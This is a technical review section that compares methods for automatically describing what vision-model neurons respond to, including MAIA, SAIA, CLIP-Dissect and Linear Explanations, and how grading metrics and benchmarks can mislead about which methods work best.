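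### Recall, precision and correlation

Suppose a neuron returns 1 for poodles and 0 for everything else, and a dataset includes 600 images of dogs, 30 of them poodles. A crowd worker who sees only the neuron's top 15 images will accept the label "dog", because they never see the 570 other dogs that leave the neuron at zero. Such a test measures what Oikarinen and colleagues call recall, the share of activating images that fit the description, but not precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron.

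| Description | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 30 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dog | 600 | 100% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Animal | 2,000 | 100% | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| White poodle | 10 | 33% | 100% | 0.58 |

The last column is the Pearson correlation between activation and concept presence, which falls when a description is too broad and also when it is too narrow:

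ρ = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here N is the number of images, aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a and of c.

Correlation also depends on weak activations. Suppose a second neuron returns 10 for poodles, 4 for all other dogs and 0 for everything else. Its top 15 images are still all poodles, but its correlation is 0.95 with "dog" and only 0.50 with "poodle". Someone who looks only at the top images cannot tell the two neurons apart. An agent that follows MAIA's instruction to report what "maximally activates" a neuron should answer "poodle" for both.

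Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons for recall and precision in 2023. The next step for vision models was to generate test images.

### Grading with generated images

CoSy, a benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether images that fit a description activate the neuron it describes. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who used CoSy to test their own method, LINE, explain that an image generator makes pictures of the described concept. The benchmark then compares how strongly the neuron activates on these pictures and on ordinary photographs. One score, the AUC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the activations on photographs.

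CoSy would detect the error in calling the first neuron "dog", since most of the generated dogs would not activate it. But "white poodle" would get as high an AUC as "poodle", because CoSy does not penalize a description for leaving out the other poodles. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that neither of CoSy's scores passes all the sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

They also found that a method can score higher when it uses the same image generator as the benchmark. LINE and CoSy both used Stable Diffusion XL. When LINE used a different generator, FLUX, in its search, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The two versions of LINE did about equally well on a correlation test that used only real photographs. This adds to the doubt about MAIA's improvement with DALL-E 3, which also made the test images.

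The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes, LINE had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), in which a language model summarises captions of the image regions that most activate a neuron. On correlation, LINE scored 0.036 and DnD 0.057.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIEVE, a system that groups the images that most activate a neuron, finds candidate concepts for each group, and generates pictures of each concept to test whether they activate the neuron. For one neuron, SIEVE found the candidates "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the coats activated the neuron 98% of the time and pictures of the beards 26% of the time, so SIEVE kept only "curly dense coat".

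On a late layer of ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts activated their neurons in 86% of generated images, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 51% for DnD. Part of SIEVE's lead comes from removing concepts that fail this same test. Ji and colleagues criticise MAIA for concentrating on highly activating images, but the comparison does not include MAIA.

### Measuring correlation with crowd workers

The San Diego study did include MAIA. Oikarinen and colleagues circulated a first version in 2025 and published a larger one, *Beyond Top Activations*, at a computer vision conference in 2026. They wanted people to judge whether each concept appeared in each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, but with three raters per image, this would have cost about $600 per description.

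Most concepts are too rare for a small random sample to work. If 0.3% of images show poodles, a random sample of 180 images will contain none 58% of the time, and the correlation for "poodle" then can't be estimated. The researchers instead used importance sampling, which favours the images that contribute most to the sum in the formula, mainly those that show the concept and activate the neuron strongly. Since nobody knows in advance which images show the concept, they made a first guess using SigLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image.

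The sampling would bias the result if every image counted equally. An image with ten times its usual chance of selection therefore counts a tenth as much, which keeps the estimate right on average. The researchers also mixed in some uniform sampling so that images SigLIP misjudges can still be selected. The method needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. The 2025 version reported a saving of about 30 times.

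Rater errors were the other obstacle. In a trial on ImageNet classes, crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. At that rate, a worker looking for poodles in the 10,000 images above would mark about 23 of the 30 poodles, but also about 2,300 images without any.

The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the votes on each image into a probability that the concept is present:

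P(present | votes) = P(votes | present) P(present) / [P(votes | present) P(present) + P(votes | absent) P(absent)]

P(present) is the probability, before anyone votes, that the concept is present in the image. If it is 5%, three "yes" votes out of three raise it to 66%, but two out of three raise it to only 15%. A majority vote would treat the concept as definitely present in both cases. P(present) can also come from SigLIP's estimate for the image, in which case the final score combines human votes with a model's output. Pooling the votes this way reduced the number of ratings by a factor of about three (five in the 2025 version).

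Together, the two techniques made the study about 40 times cheaper. The team graded 1,000 descriptions for $2,160, using 180 images per description and three raters per image. They expected the estimate for any one description to be off by 20% to 25%, so the averages over 100 neurons are much more reliable than the individual scores.

### The ranking

The neurons came from the last block of ResNet-50 and a late layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, both trained as classifiers on ImageNet. These layers should have suited MAIA because its experiments had helped most with late-layer neurons in its authors' own tests.

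To save money, the researchers first scored eight methods using SigLIP instead of human raters, then had crowd workers rate the best five. One of these, INVERT, chooses the class name that best separates a neuron's high activations from its low ones. Another, Linear Explanations, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but the researchers limited it to a single concept.

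*Beyond Top Activations* gives these average correlations for 100 neurons per model, with and without SigLIP's guess as the starting probability:

| Method | ResNet-50, votes and SigLIP | ResNet-50, votes alone | ViT-B/16, votes and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
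| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in all four columns. MAIA came last in three and third in the other, where SigLIP's predictions helped determine the scores. The 2025 version of the study, which used half as many images and two raters instead of three, also ranked Linear Explanations first and CLIP-Dissect second on average.

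Linear Explanations' lead over MAIA is very unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of 0.006 or less in all four comparisons. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain, because on votes alone the p-values were 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B/16. The researchers did not publish p-values for MAIA against the other three methods. On ResNet-50 with votes alone, MAIA trailed CLIP-Dissect by 0.014, which could easily be chance because each average has a standard error of about 0.01.

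The test also favoured Linear Explanations. This method uses SigLIP's predictions about each image to find a concept that tracks the neuron's activations, which is close to what the researchers then measured. The columns that include SigLIP's predictions may favour it further, but it still beat MAIA when only human votes counted.

The screening round supports one of MAIA's original results, its advantage over MILAN, the baseline that Rott Shaham and colleagues chose. With SigLIP as the rater, MAIA scored 0.140 on ResNet-50 and 0.150 on ViT-B/16, while MILAN scored 0.092 and 0.019. CLIP-Dissect scored higher than both, at 0.190 and 0.185. In the original tests, CLIP-Dissect had matched MAIA on the two convolutional models.

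All the scores are low. The highest correlation in the table, 0.245, means that the concept's presence accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activation. A few ViT neurons were much easier to describe. One of them, which scored above 0.5, seems to activate only for Alpine ibex and other mountain goats. The team found no very high scores in ResNet-50, perhaps because its neurons are more polysemantic; one activates for both trains and invertebrates.

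Small differences in correlation may still matter in practice. The researchers took class names from other datasets, found the ResNet-50 neuron whose description best matched each name, and tested how well that neuron detected the class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Linear Explanations found the best detectors, with an average AUC of 0.787, followed by CLIP-Dissect (0.763), INVERT (0.751) and DnD (0.697). On a dataset of scenes, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations were nearly tied. The researchers did not run this test on MAIA.

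### Did the set-up put MAIA at a disadvantage?

Oikarinen and colleagues note that some of the poor ViT scores may be due to how they ran methods that need a map of where a neuron responded. In the ViT layer they studied, only one position in the network affects the prediction, so each neuron returns a single number per image instead of a map. They gave these methods a map filled with that number everywhere, which they say is not how such methods are meant to work.

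The caveat concerns methods built for maps, such as Network Dissection and MILAN, and does not name MAIA. MAIA's masked images also depend on a map, so MAIA may have lacked useful information without one. But this cannot explain why it ranked last on ResNet-50, where maps were available.

The ResNet-50 test may have had a different mismatch. MAIA's original tools return a neuron's highest activation anywhere in an image, but the researchers graded descriptions against its average activation over the image. If they left the tools unchanged, a small object that activates the neuron in one spot would have seemed more important to MAIA than it was in the grading.

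The crowd workers may also have favoured simple descriptions. They were not experts, and they had to select the images that "contain" the described concept, which is easier for "ground beetle" than for a phrase about visual style. Their agreement was low, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the earlier trial with clear ImageNet classes, workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77.

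### Cost and failed runs

MAIA was by far the most expensive of the five methods. Even with GPT-4o, which was cheaper and better than the original GPT-4V, the researchers paid about $65 to describe 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 to describe 100 ViT neurons. At those prices, describing every neuron would have cost about $1,300 for the ResNet-50 layer and $3,600 for the ViT layer. The team estimated that MAIA would need about 255 hours on one graphics processor for the ResNet-50 layer, or seven and a half minutes per neuron. Linear Explanations needed about an hour for the same layer, and CLIP-Dissect about five minutes.

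Prices like these are manageable for the few dozen features in *AnyBottle*, but hard to justify for thousands of neurons if a five-minute program gives descriptions that are at least as accurate.

The cost includes second attempts for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the ViT neurons, because the first run produced no description for them. Some runs ended with an answer like "Undetermined Selectivity", which crowd workers then had to look for in photographs. Such an answer may correctly report that the agent found no pattern, but it scores no better than a wrong description. The other four methods always return a concept, which may be partly right by luck.

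The researchers also tried three open models as MAIA's backbone, including Llama 3.2 with vision. None worked. They had the same problems as LLaVA-NeXT in the original tests and also lost track of the images in long prompts.

### Search, backbone or form of answer?

MAIA may have ranked low because of how it searches, the model it uses for reasoning, or the requirement to answer in a short phrase. The short-phrase requirement is the easiest to rule out, since Linear Explanations was also limited to one concept and still ranked first.

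A single phrase limits how well any method can do. With SigLIP as the rater, Linear Explanations rose from 0.241 to 0.377 on ResNet-50 and from 0.297 to 0.349 on ViT-B/16 when it could combine several weighted concepts. Longer answers don't always score higher. When INVERT could join three concepts with logical operators, it improved from 0.187 to 0.234 on ResNet-50 but fell from 0.134 to 0.110 on ViT-B/16. The weights probably help because they can express that a neuron responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another. MAIA's format allows "dogs OR cats" but can't record how strongly the neuron responds to each.

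MAIA's underlying model, GPT-4o, probably explains some of the failures. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes MAIA's result partly to uneven quality. MAIA sometimes gave the best of the five descriptions, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron. But about 27% of its ResNet-50 descriptions would have to be complete failures for the others to match CLIP-Dissect's average. A newer model should fail less often, but the study reports no results for one.

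The main cause is most likely MAIA's search, especially what it is told to search for. Oikarinen and colleagues think MAIA's descriptions were too specific because it concentrated on highly activating inputs. They consider Linear Explanations the only one of the five methods meant to explain the whole range of activations.

MAIA's tools add to the problem because none of them returns ordinary photographs with moderate or low activations. CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, by contrast, compare candidate concepts with activations across a whole dataset. For the second poodle neuron, MAIA would have to generate an image of another breed, such as a Labrador, to discover that other dogs produce an activation of 4. Even then, it would ignore the result if it followed its instruction to revise hypotheses only for higher activations.

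An agent doesn't have to work this way. It would be easy to add a tool that returns a random sample of photographs with their activations, and the agent could be prompted to predict weak responses as well as strong ones. The San Diego team changed only MAIA's backbone, so their results apply to MAIA as published and don't show how an agent with a different goal would do. *Automating interpretability with agents*, which compares agent-written explanations with those of an existing pipeline called Delphi, sets the broader goal of explanations that account for most of a feature's activations and hold up on edge cases and weaker activation patterns.

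Agents might also do better on sparse autoencoder features. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on language models could be more accurate on these, because a feature with one clear meaning is easier to describe from its top inputs alone. It is uncertain how often features in vision models are that clear. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the usual measures of how interpretable such features are. They found that the measures did not correlate with one another or with a score based on how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from its explanation.

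## Can an agent find what a vision model wrongly relies on?

Agents have found cues that a vision model wrongly relies on when the cue was familiar and had a large effect on the model's output. They did much worse when either of two cues was enough by itself. Most of these cues are spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data but not in general. For example, a classifier trained on cows that are almost always in fields may learn to rely on grass, and nobody will notice until it is tested on a cow on a beach. Neither larger models nor self-supervised training, in which a model learns without labels, solves the problem, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

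### Sorting the neurons of a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA this kind of task using Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds: labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. Each breed tends to appear against one kind of background in the training pictures, but the pairings change in the test pictures. The team trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, on 22,810 of the training pictures, and it labelled 73.1% of the test pictures correctly.

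The classifier's last layer has 512 neurons, and its answer depends on a weighted sum of their activations. If some neurons respond to breeds and others to backgrounds, a classifier that uses only the breed neurons should be more accurate when the backgrounds change. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart without pictures in which breed and background vary independently.

The team first cut the 512 neurons to 50 with ℓ1 regression. This method fits a classifier with a penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, where wⱼ is the weight on neuron j. The penalty pushes the weights of less useful neurons to exactly zero. MAIA then ran experiments on each of the 50 and selected 22 as reliable. Finally, the team fitted a logistic regression without the penalty to those 22 neurons, using images with the same misleading backgrounds as the training set.

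| Neurons | Who or what chose them | Pictures used for fitting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Nobody (original model) | Misleading | 73.1% |
| 50 | ℓ1 regression | Misleading | 77.9% |
| 22 | Chance, from the 50 | Misleading | 70.5% |
| 22 | ℓ1 regression | Misleading | 75.7% |
| 23 | MILAN | Misleading | 78.6% |
| 23 | GPT-4V, from exemplars only | Misleading | 69.0% |
| 22 | MAIA | Misleading | 83.7% |
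| 147 | ℓ1 regression | Balanced | 83.0% |
| 22 | ℓ1 regression | Balanced | 86.5% |

MAIA's selection of neurons raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the original model, but 4.8 of those points came from first cutting 512 neurons to 50. A better comparison is ℓ1 regression, which chose 22 neurons using the same misleading pictures and scored 8 points lower than MAIA. ℓ1 regression keeps whatever predicts the label, and in those pictures the background predicts it well. With a balanced set, in which background did not predict breed, ℓ1 regression reached 86.5% accuracy using only 320 pictures.

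The comparison with ℓ1 regression is slightly uneven because its classifier kept the penalty and MAIA's did not. Dropping the penalty cannot explain MAIA's lead, though, since the random selections also went without it and did worse. MAIA's lead over MILAN is less certain because each produced only one selection. Their accuracies differed by 5.1 points, while accuracy among the 100 random selections varied by about 5 points.

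### What the prompt gave away

Rott Shaham and colleagues stress that MAIA had no balanced pictures to work from and that they never told it which breed went with which background. Their prompt still gave MAIA substantial guidance, listing the four breeds and the five backgrounds (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow) and suggesting that it test the effects of breeds and background features.

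MAIA could also make its own balanced pictures by asking its image generator for a corgi in each of the five places. That generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is closely related to version 1.4, which produced Spawrious, so MAIA's test pictures probably looked much like the ones the classifier was trained on. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can check a suspicion it is given, one neuron at a time, but not that it would have suspected the backgrounds by itself.

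The prompt's definition of a spurious neuron was also broader than the usual one. To count as "selective", a neuron had to activate for a single breed in every setting, and not even weakly for any other breed. Everything else was "spurious", and MAIA had to lean towards that label when unsure. For example, a neuron that responds to short legs would activate for both corgis and dachshunds in any setting, so MAIA would have to label it spurious even though it ignores the background.

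This strictness probably helped. Rejecting a useful neuron does little harm if other neurons carry the same information, while keeping one background neuron lets the new classifier use the shortcut again. But the strictness also means that the 28 rejected neurons can't be treated as a list of background detectors, and getting such a list would require a different prompt.

### Looking for biases in an ImageNet classifier

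Rott Shaham and colleagues also had MAIA look for biases in ResNet-152, the ImageNet classifier whose neurons it had described. They connected MAIA to the classifier's output for one class, such as "flagpole". MAIA had to find settings in which the classifier gave that class a low probability even though the object was present, or show that the classifier preferred some subset of the class.

The team call this an exploratory experiment that found only broad kinds of failure. They show results for a handful of classes and had no known answers to compare them with, so they report no error rate. For some classes, including "flagpole", MAIA reported that nothing it tried made much difference to the classifier's behavior.

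That flagpole result is a good reason to worry about MAIA's tools. The classifier may rely on the flag, and testing this requires a picture of a bare pole. But Rott Shaham and colleagues give a flagpole without a flag as an example of a prompt that Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to follow. If the generator adds a flag to every pole, the classifier's scores will hardly change, and an agent that doesn't check the pictures will conclude that the flag makes no difference to the classifier.

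### MAIA's documented mistakes

Stable Diffusion also tended to assign properties to the wrong object in a scene. InstructPix2Pix, MAIA's editing tool, sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much or too little of the picture. It had trouble with edits that depended on an object's position relative to others, and with unusual ones such as replacing a person with a vase. According to Rott Shaham and colleagues, these errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer.

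A spurious feature by definition usually appears with the object, so testing for it requires an unusual edit that shows one without the other. Such pictures are rare in the generator's training data, and they are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

The other documented error was MAIA's own tendency to sometimes settle on a single high-scoring picture, as in the underwater run. Two more pictures, one of the same subject on land and one of something else underwater, would have shown whether the water mattered. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that a person still has to supervise MAIA. They also warn users not to treat a search that finds no problem as proof that there is none.

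### SAIA makes the agent predict first

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step that MAIA lacked. Their Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent, SAIA, has to use its conclusion to predict how the vision model will score new pictures before the conclusion counts as final. Several members of the MAIA team, including Rott Shaham, worked on it. A run goes as follows:

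1. SAIA experiments much as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion, such as "the model prefers suits in corporate settings".
2. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. All 20 include the object, here a suit. Only the first ten include the suspected cue.
3. An image generator makes the pictures, and the vision model scores them.
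4. If the average scores of the two groups differ by more than a set threshold, SAIA stops.
5. If they don't, SAIA receives the pictures and scores, together with the ten real photographs that scored highest. It draws up new hypotheses and returns to step 1.

Li and colleagues call steps 2 to 5 self-reflection. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches the limit of ten, SAIA returns the conclusion that predicted best. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

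The suit example comes from the conference poster by Li and colleagues. SAIA looked at the top-scoring photographs and then tested whether the model relied on black suits, using pictures that scored 0.75, 0.63 and 0.22. Next it tested corporate settings, where the pictures scored 0.83, 0.39 and 0.76, and concluded that the model relied on them. In the self-check, however, some corporate pictures scored low and some other pictures scored high. SAIA then tested the angle of view and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the model responded to suits on men. In the second self-check, the pictures shown from the predicted high group scored 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those from the predicted low group scored 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

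The prompt for step 5 presents the failed conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier for the model to criticise. It also tells SAIA to group all the high-scoring pictures, whichever group they were meant for, and look for what they share. This puts the pictures that broke the prediction, which are the useful ones, next to those that fitted it. In another run, SAIA concluded that a model preferred teddy bears in educational settings. The failed check showed that classrooms without people scored only moderately and the highest scores went to bears with a child playing with them.

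SAIA also differs from MAIA in its backbone, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. It can edit existing photographs, including exemplars, which MAIA could not. Its prompt omits MAIA's rule to revise hypotheses only after a higher activation.

The self-check is better at catching a wrong cue than a cue that is too narrow. Suppose a bird detector relies on beaches and SAIA concludes that it prefers "birds on tropical beaches at sunset". All ten pictures in the high group will contain a beach. The low group will probably show birds in forests, gardens and towns, so the two groups' scores will differ clearly and SAIA will stop. The mistake would show up only if the low group included some ordinary beaches at midday.

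### Models built to have a weakness

To find out how often SAIA was right, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors with a known reliance. Each combines two existing models. Grounding DINO looks for the object and gives it a score, s. A second model checks for the cue: SigLIP for most cues, and FairFace, which estimates age and gender from faces, for the rest. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, the output is

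- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the picture contains no bird;
- s if it contains a bird on a beach;
- (1 − α)s if it contains a bird somewhere else.

The number α sets the strength of the reliance. A high α means a strong reliance, because the appendix shows accuracy collapsing as α rises and the formula on the poster contains 1 − α. The main text of the paper instead calls α the factor that multiplies the score, which would make a high α mean a weak reliance. If a bird scores 0.89 on a beach, it scores about 0.09 elsewhere when α is 0.9, and about 0.45 when α is 0.5.

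| Built-in reliance | Example | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red buses | 25 |
| Material | Ceramic vases | 6 |
| Setting | Birds on a beach | 33 |
| State of the object | Keyboards in use | 7 |
| Age or gender, as in common stereotypes | Aprons on women | 30 |
| Age or gender, reversed | Aprons on men | 30 |

The appendix lists these models individually, and the lists total 131, one more than the paper reports. Li and colleagues count 18 types of reliance, but these include five colours, six settings, two materials, two genders and two age groups. An agent covers all 18 types if it tests colour, material, surroundings, the state of the object and the people near it.

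SAIA's prompt contains much of that list. It mentions settings, race, gender, age, lighting and camera angle as possible biases, and its two sample answers are preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on a beach. As in the Spawrious experiment, the agent began with a good idea of what to look for.

The effects are also large. When α is 0.9, a bird away from the beach scores about the same as no bird at all, which would be hard to overlook. Even when α is 0.5, losing the cue halves the score. A trained model may depend far less on a background, but the benchmark's main results don't include any reliance weaker than α = 0.5.

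### How well SAIA did

Li and colleagues gave each description a predictiveness score. A language model used the description to request ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The team labelled the vision model's actual score on each picture as high or low and counted how many of the 20 predictions were right.

SAIA's average score rose over successive rounds of self-reflection and approached the score of the correct descriptions, which served as a ceiling, for both strong (α = 0.9) and weaker (α = 0.5) reliances. For the weaker ones, the score started lower, fluctuated more in the early rounds, and took more rounds to level off, at a lower value.

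SAIA scored higher than three alternatives at both strengths. The first, like MILAN, described the reliance from top-scoring pictures alone. The second was a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone but no self-reflection. The third ran ten of these agents separately and kept the description with the highest predictiveness score.

The comparison with ten agents is the most informative because it tests whether SAIA wins only by getting more attempts. SAIA can run for ten rounds, while the older design gets the best of ten separate runs. The older design also had an unfair advantage, since the team picked its best run using the same score that they then reported. SAIA still did better, usually after only two to four rounds. Feeding failed predictions back to the agent seems to help in a way that starting again does not, perhaps because ten agents with the same backbone and tools all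 make the same first guess.

In a second test, GPT-4 read the correct description and chose which of two candidates was closer to it, ten times for each pair. For strong reliances, it preferred SAIA's description to those of the three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons. SAIA's lead was smaller for weaker reliances.

That is a modest lead, since the alternative won about four times in ten. The published margins of error are 2 to 3 points, which is about right if the 1,300 or so judgements in each comparison are independent. But GPT-4 will often give the same answer when given the same pair again. If it always did, there would be only 130 independent judgements and the margin would be about 8 points, so 59% would be only just distinguishable from an even split. As with MAIA's synthetic neurons, a forced choice also doesn't show how many descriptions were right.

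### When the cue is unexpected

SAIA scored lower on detectors with reversed stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, though its scores improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues think the backbone model's learned associations narrowed the hypotheses it generated. For example, a model trained on many descriptions of women in aprons may not propose a test with men.

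Image generators have similar biases. The one SAIA used almost always drew a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie". If every test picture contains a man, the agent cannot learn that a tie detector depends on men, because it has no pictures without a man for comparison.

Li and colleagues tested this with only one detector, a tie detector that relied on men. Whenever SAIA asked for "a person", they changed the request to "a man" or "a woman", and they varied the share changed to "a man" from none to all. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it took more rounds when the generator favoured men. SAIA could still ask for women explicitly, so the altered prompts delayed the right experiment but didn't prevent it.

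They also simulated an unreliable generator by replacing half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these cases and either ignored the bad pictures or tried another method, such as editing an exemplar. This is better than MAIA, which was misled by bad images, but unrelated pictures are easy to spot. The errors that image tools really make are closer to a flagpole that still has its flag, or an edit that adds a dark jacket along with the bow tie, and these are harder to notice.

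### Two cues at once

Li and colleagues built ten more detectors with two cues each. Five required both cues. One bench detector, for example, was built to detect wooden benches on a beach. The other five required only one of the two, so either wood or a beach was enough.

| | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues needed: MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both cues needed: SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
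| Either cue enough: MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either cue enough: SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Self-reflection made a clear difference where both cues were needed. Even with so few models, a gap of four to zero would arise by chance about one time in 20. An agent that has concluded only "wooden benches" will make pictures of wooden benches in parks and streets for its high group. These pictures score low, so the check fails and the agent has a reason to look at the setting.

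Where either cue was enough, SAIA did barely better than MAIA. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one attribute. The self-check allows this because, if the agent concludes "wooden benches", its high group will score high, and the metal and plastic benches in its low group will score low unless some are on a beach. But early stopping can explain only one of SAIA's five runs, since in three others it found neither cue.

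The usual way of running a controlled experiment may explain those three:

| Test picture | Both cues needed | Either cue enough |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench on a beach | high | high |
| Metal bench on a beach | low | high |
| Wooden bench in a city | low | high |
| Metal bench in a city | low | low |

If the detector needs both cues, an agent that starts with the first picture and changes one thing at a time will see the score drop both times. If either cue is enough, the score won't drop, and the agent may conclude that neither material nor setting matters. It would do better to start with a low-scoring picture, such as the metal bench in a city, and add one cue at a time. SAIA's exemplars are the highest-scoring pictures, which makes the agent more likely to start with one of those instead.

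For the bench detector that accepted either wood or a beach, SAIA answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the agent mistook something that usually accompanies the real cue for the cue itself, as vision models do when they rely on spurious features.

### Does SAIA mark its own homework?

The self-check and the predictiveness score are nearly the same test. In each, a language model uses the description to write ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low, a generator makes the images, and the vision model scores them. The self-check compares the two groups' average scores and the predictiveness score counts correct predictions, but a description that does well on one should usually do well on the other. SAIA keeps working until it passes the self-check, so part of any rise in the predictiveness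 score is expected.

The final score does use new pictures, which removes one source of error, because a description no longer benefits from a few pictures that happened to favor it in the self-check. The generator may also have changed, since the self-check used FLUX and the appendix lists DALL-E 3 as "used for the evaluation".

New pictures won't expose a wrong description if both generators have learned the same associations. Suppose a suit detector relies on men, but SAIA concludes that it relies on corporate settings. If the first generator mostly puts men in offices and women at garden parties, the office pictures will score higher because they show more men, and SAIA will stop. The second generator will then produce similar pictures, so the wrong description will also get a good final score.

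GPT-4's preference for SAIA's descriptions and the test with two cues avoid this problem because they depend on the known answers. Both show an improvement, as the predictiveness scores do, so the improvement is real. However, GPT-4's preference is a better guide to its size, and it was only about 60%. The team could also have tested the descriptions on real photographs, since the benchmark models can score any picture.

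### CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues did use real photographs for two widely used models. These were CLIP, which scored each picture against a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist", and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving. According to SAIA's reports, CLIP relied on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8 favoured pedestrians seen from the side at urban crossings, and bikers seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

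To check these conclusions, the team selected real photographs with and without each cue. The table shows the average scores with the cue, then without it:

| Concept | Model | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
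| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The scores differ in the predicted direction in all ten comparisons, which Li and colleagues consider strong support for SAIA's conclusions. For CLIP, the differences shrink to 0.02 for teachers and 0.01 for wine glasses on real photographs. CLIP's scores fall in a narrow range, so small differences can matter, but the table has no margins of error and these two could easily be due to chance. The paper's illustrations rescale the scores, which makes the differences look much bigger.

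The differences grow for YOLOv8, and the one for pedestrians is large. But in real photographs, people on a crossing are often close to the camera and in full view, while people elsewhere may be far away or half hidden behind parked cars. Size and visibility may therefore explain some of the drop from 0.49 to 0.07. Such differences between photographs may explain more of the biker result, because the angle made a difference of only 0.03 on generated pictures. Photographs of the same person at the same distance, on and off a crossing, would help show how much of the drop comes from the crossing itself.

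Li and colleagues leave it to the people who use the models to judge whether these reliances are wrong. A teacher's face and clothes don't show that they teach, so a model asked for a picture of a teacher can use little except the surroundings. SAIA's procedure treats this finding the same as the one about pedestrians, even though a driving system that misses people away from crossings could kill someone.

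### Other ways to find the cue

Researchers have also looked for spurious features without agents. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a trained model's internal activations into directions that stand for concepts, then looks for directions that carry a bias, without labels marking which pictures are biased. Suppressing such a direction substantially improved accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures in two standard tests, one with birds on land and water and one with celebrity faces.

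This requires access to the model's internals, which SAIA doesn't need. SAIA works on any vision model that gives pictures a score, and it returns a sentence that a person can read and dispute, but that sentence does not repair the model. In MAIA's Spawrious experiment, the team repaired the model by dropping neurons that MAIA had sorted.

*S²COPE* (2026) classifies medical images using readable concepts, so that people can filter out misleading ones. In a collection of 29,967 pictures of skin lesions, doctors' coloured calibration patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. The method learns to propose concepts that help classify the pictures, and it proposed "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being told about the patches. People then used labels for the patches to choose which concepts to filter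 out.

The filter flagged 83.4% of the pictures that contained a patch, and 95.5% of the pictures it flagged contained one. Before filtering, adding a patch to a correctly classified picture of a malignant lesion made the classifier get it wrong 74.9% of the time. After retraining on the filtered pictures, the figure was 59.9%.

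## Does an agent that picks its own experiments beat one reading of prepared results?

So far, agents that pick their own experiments have not reliably beaten a single reading of prepared results. In the most direct comparison, such an agent explained the parts of language-model circuits about as well as the same model did after reading prepared results once. Other agents have beaten one-pass methods on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but mostly on tests that closely resemble the ones the agents use while they work.

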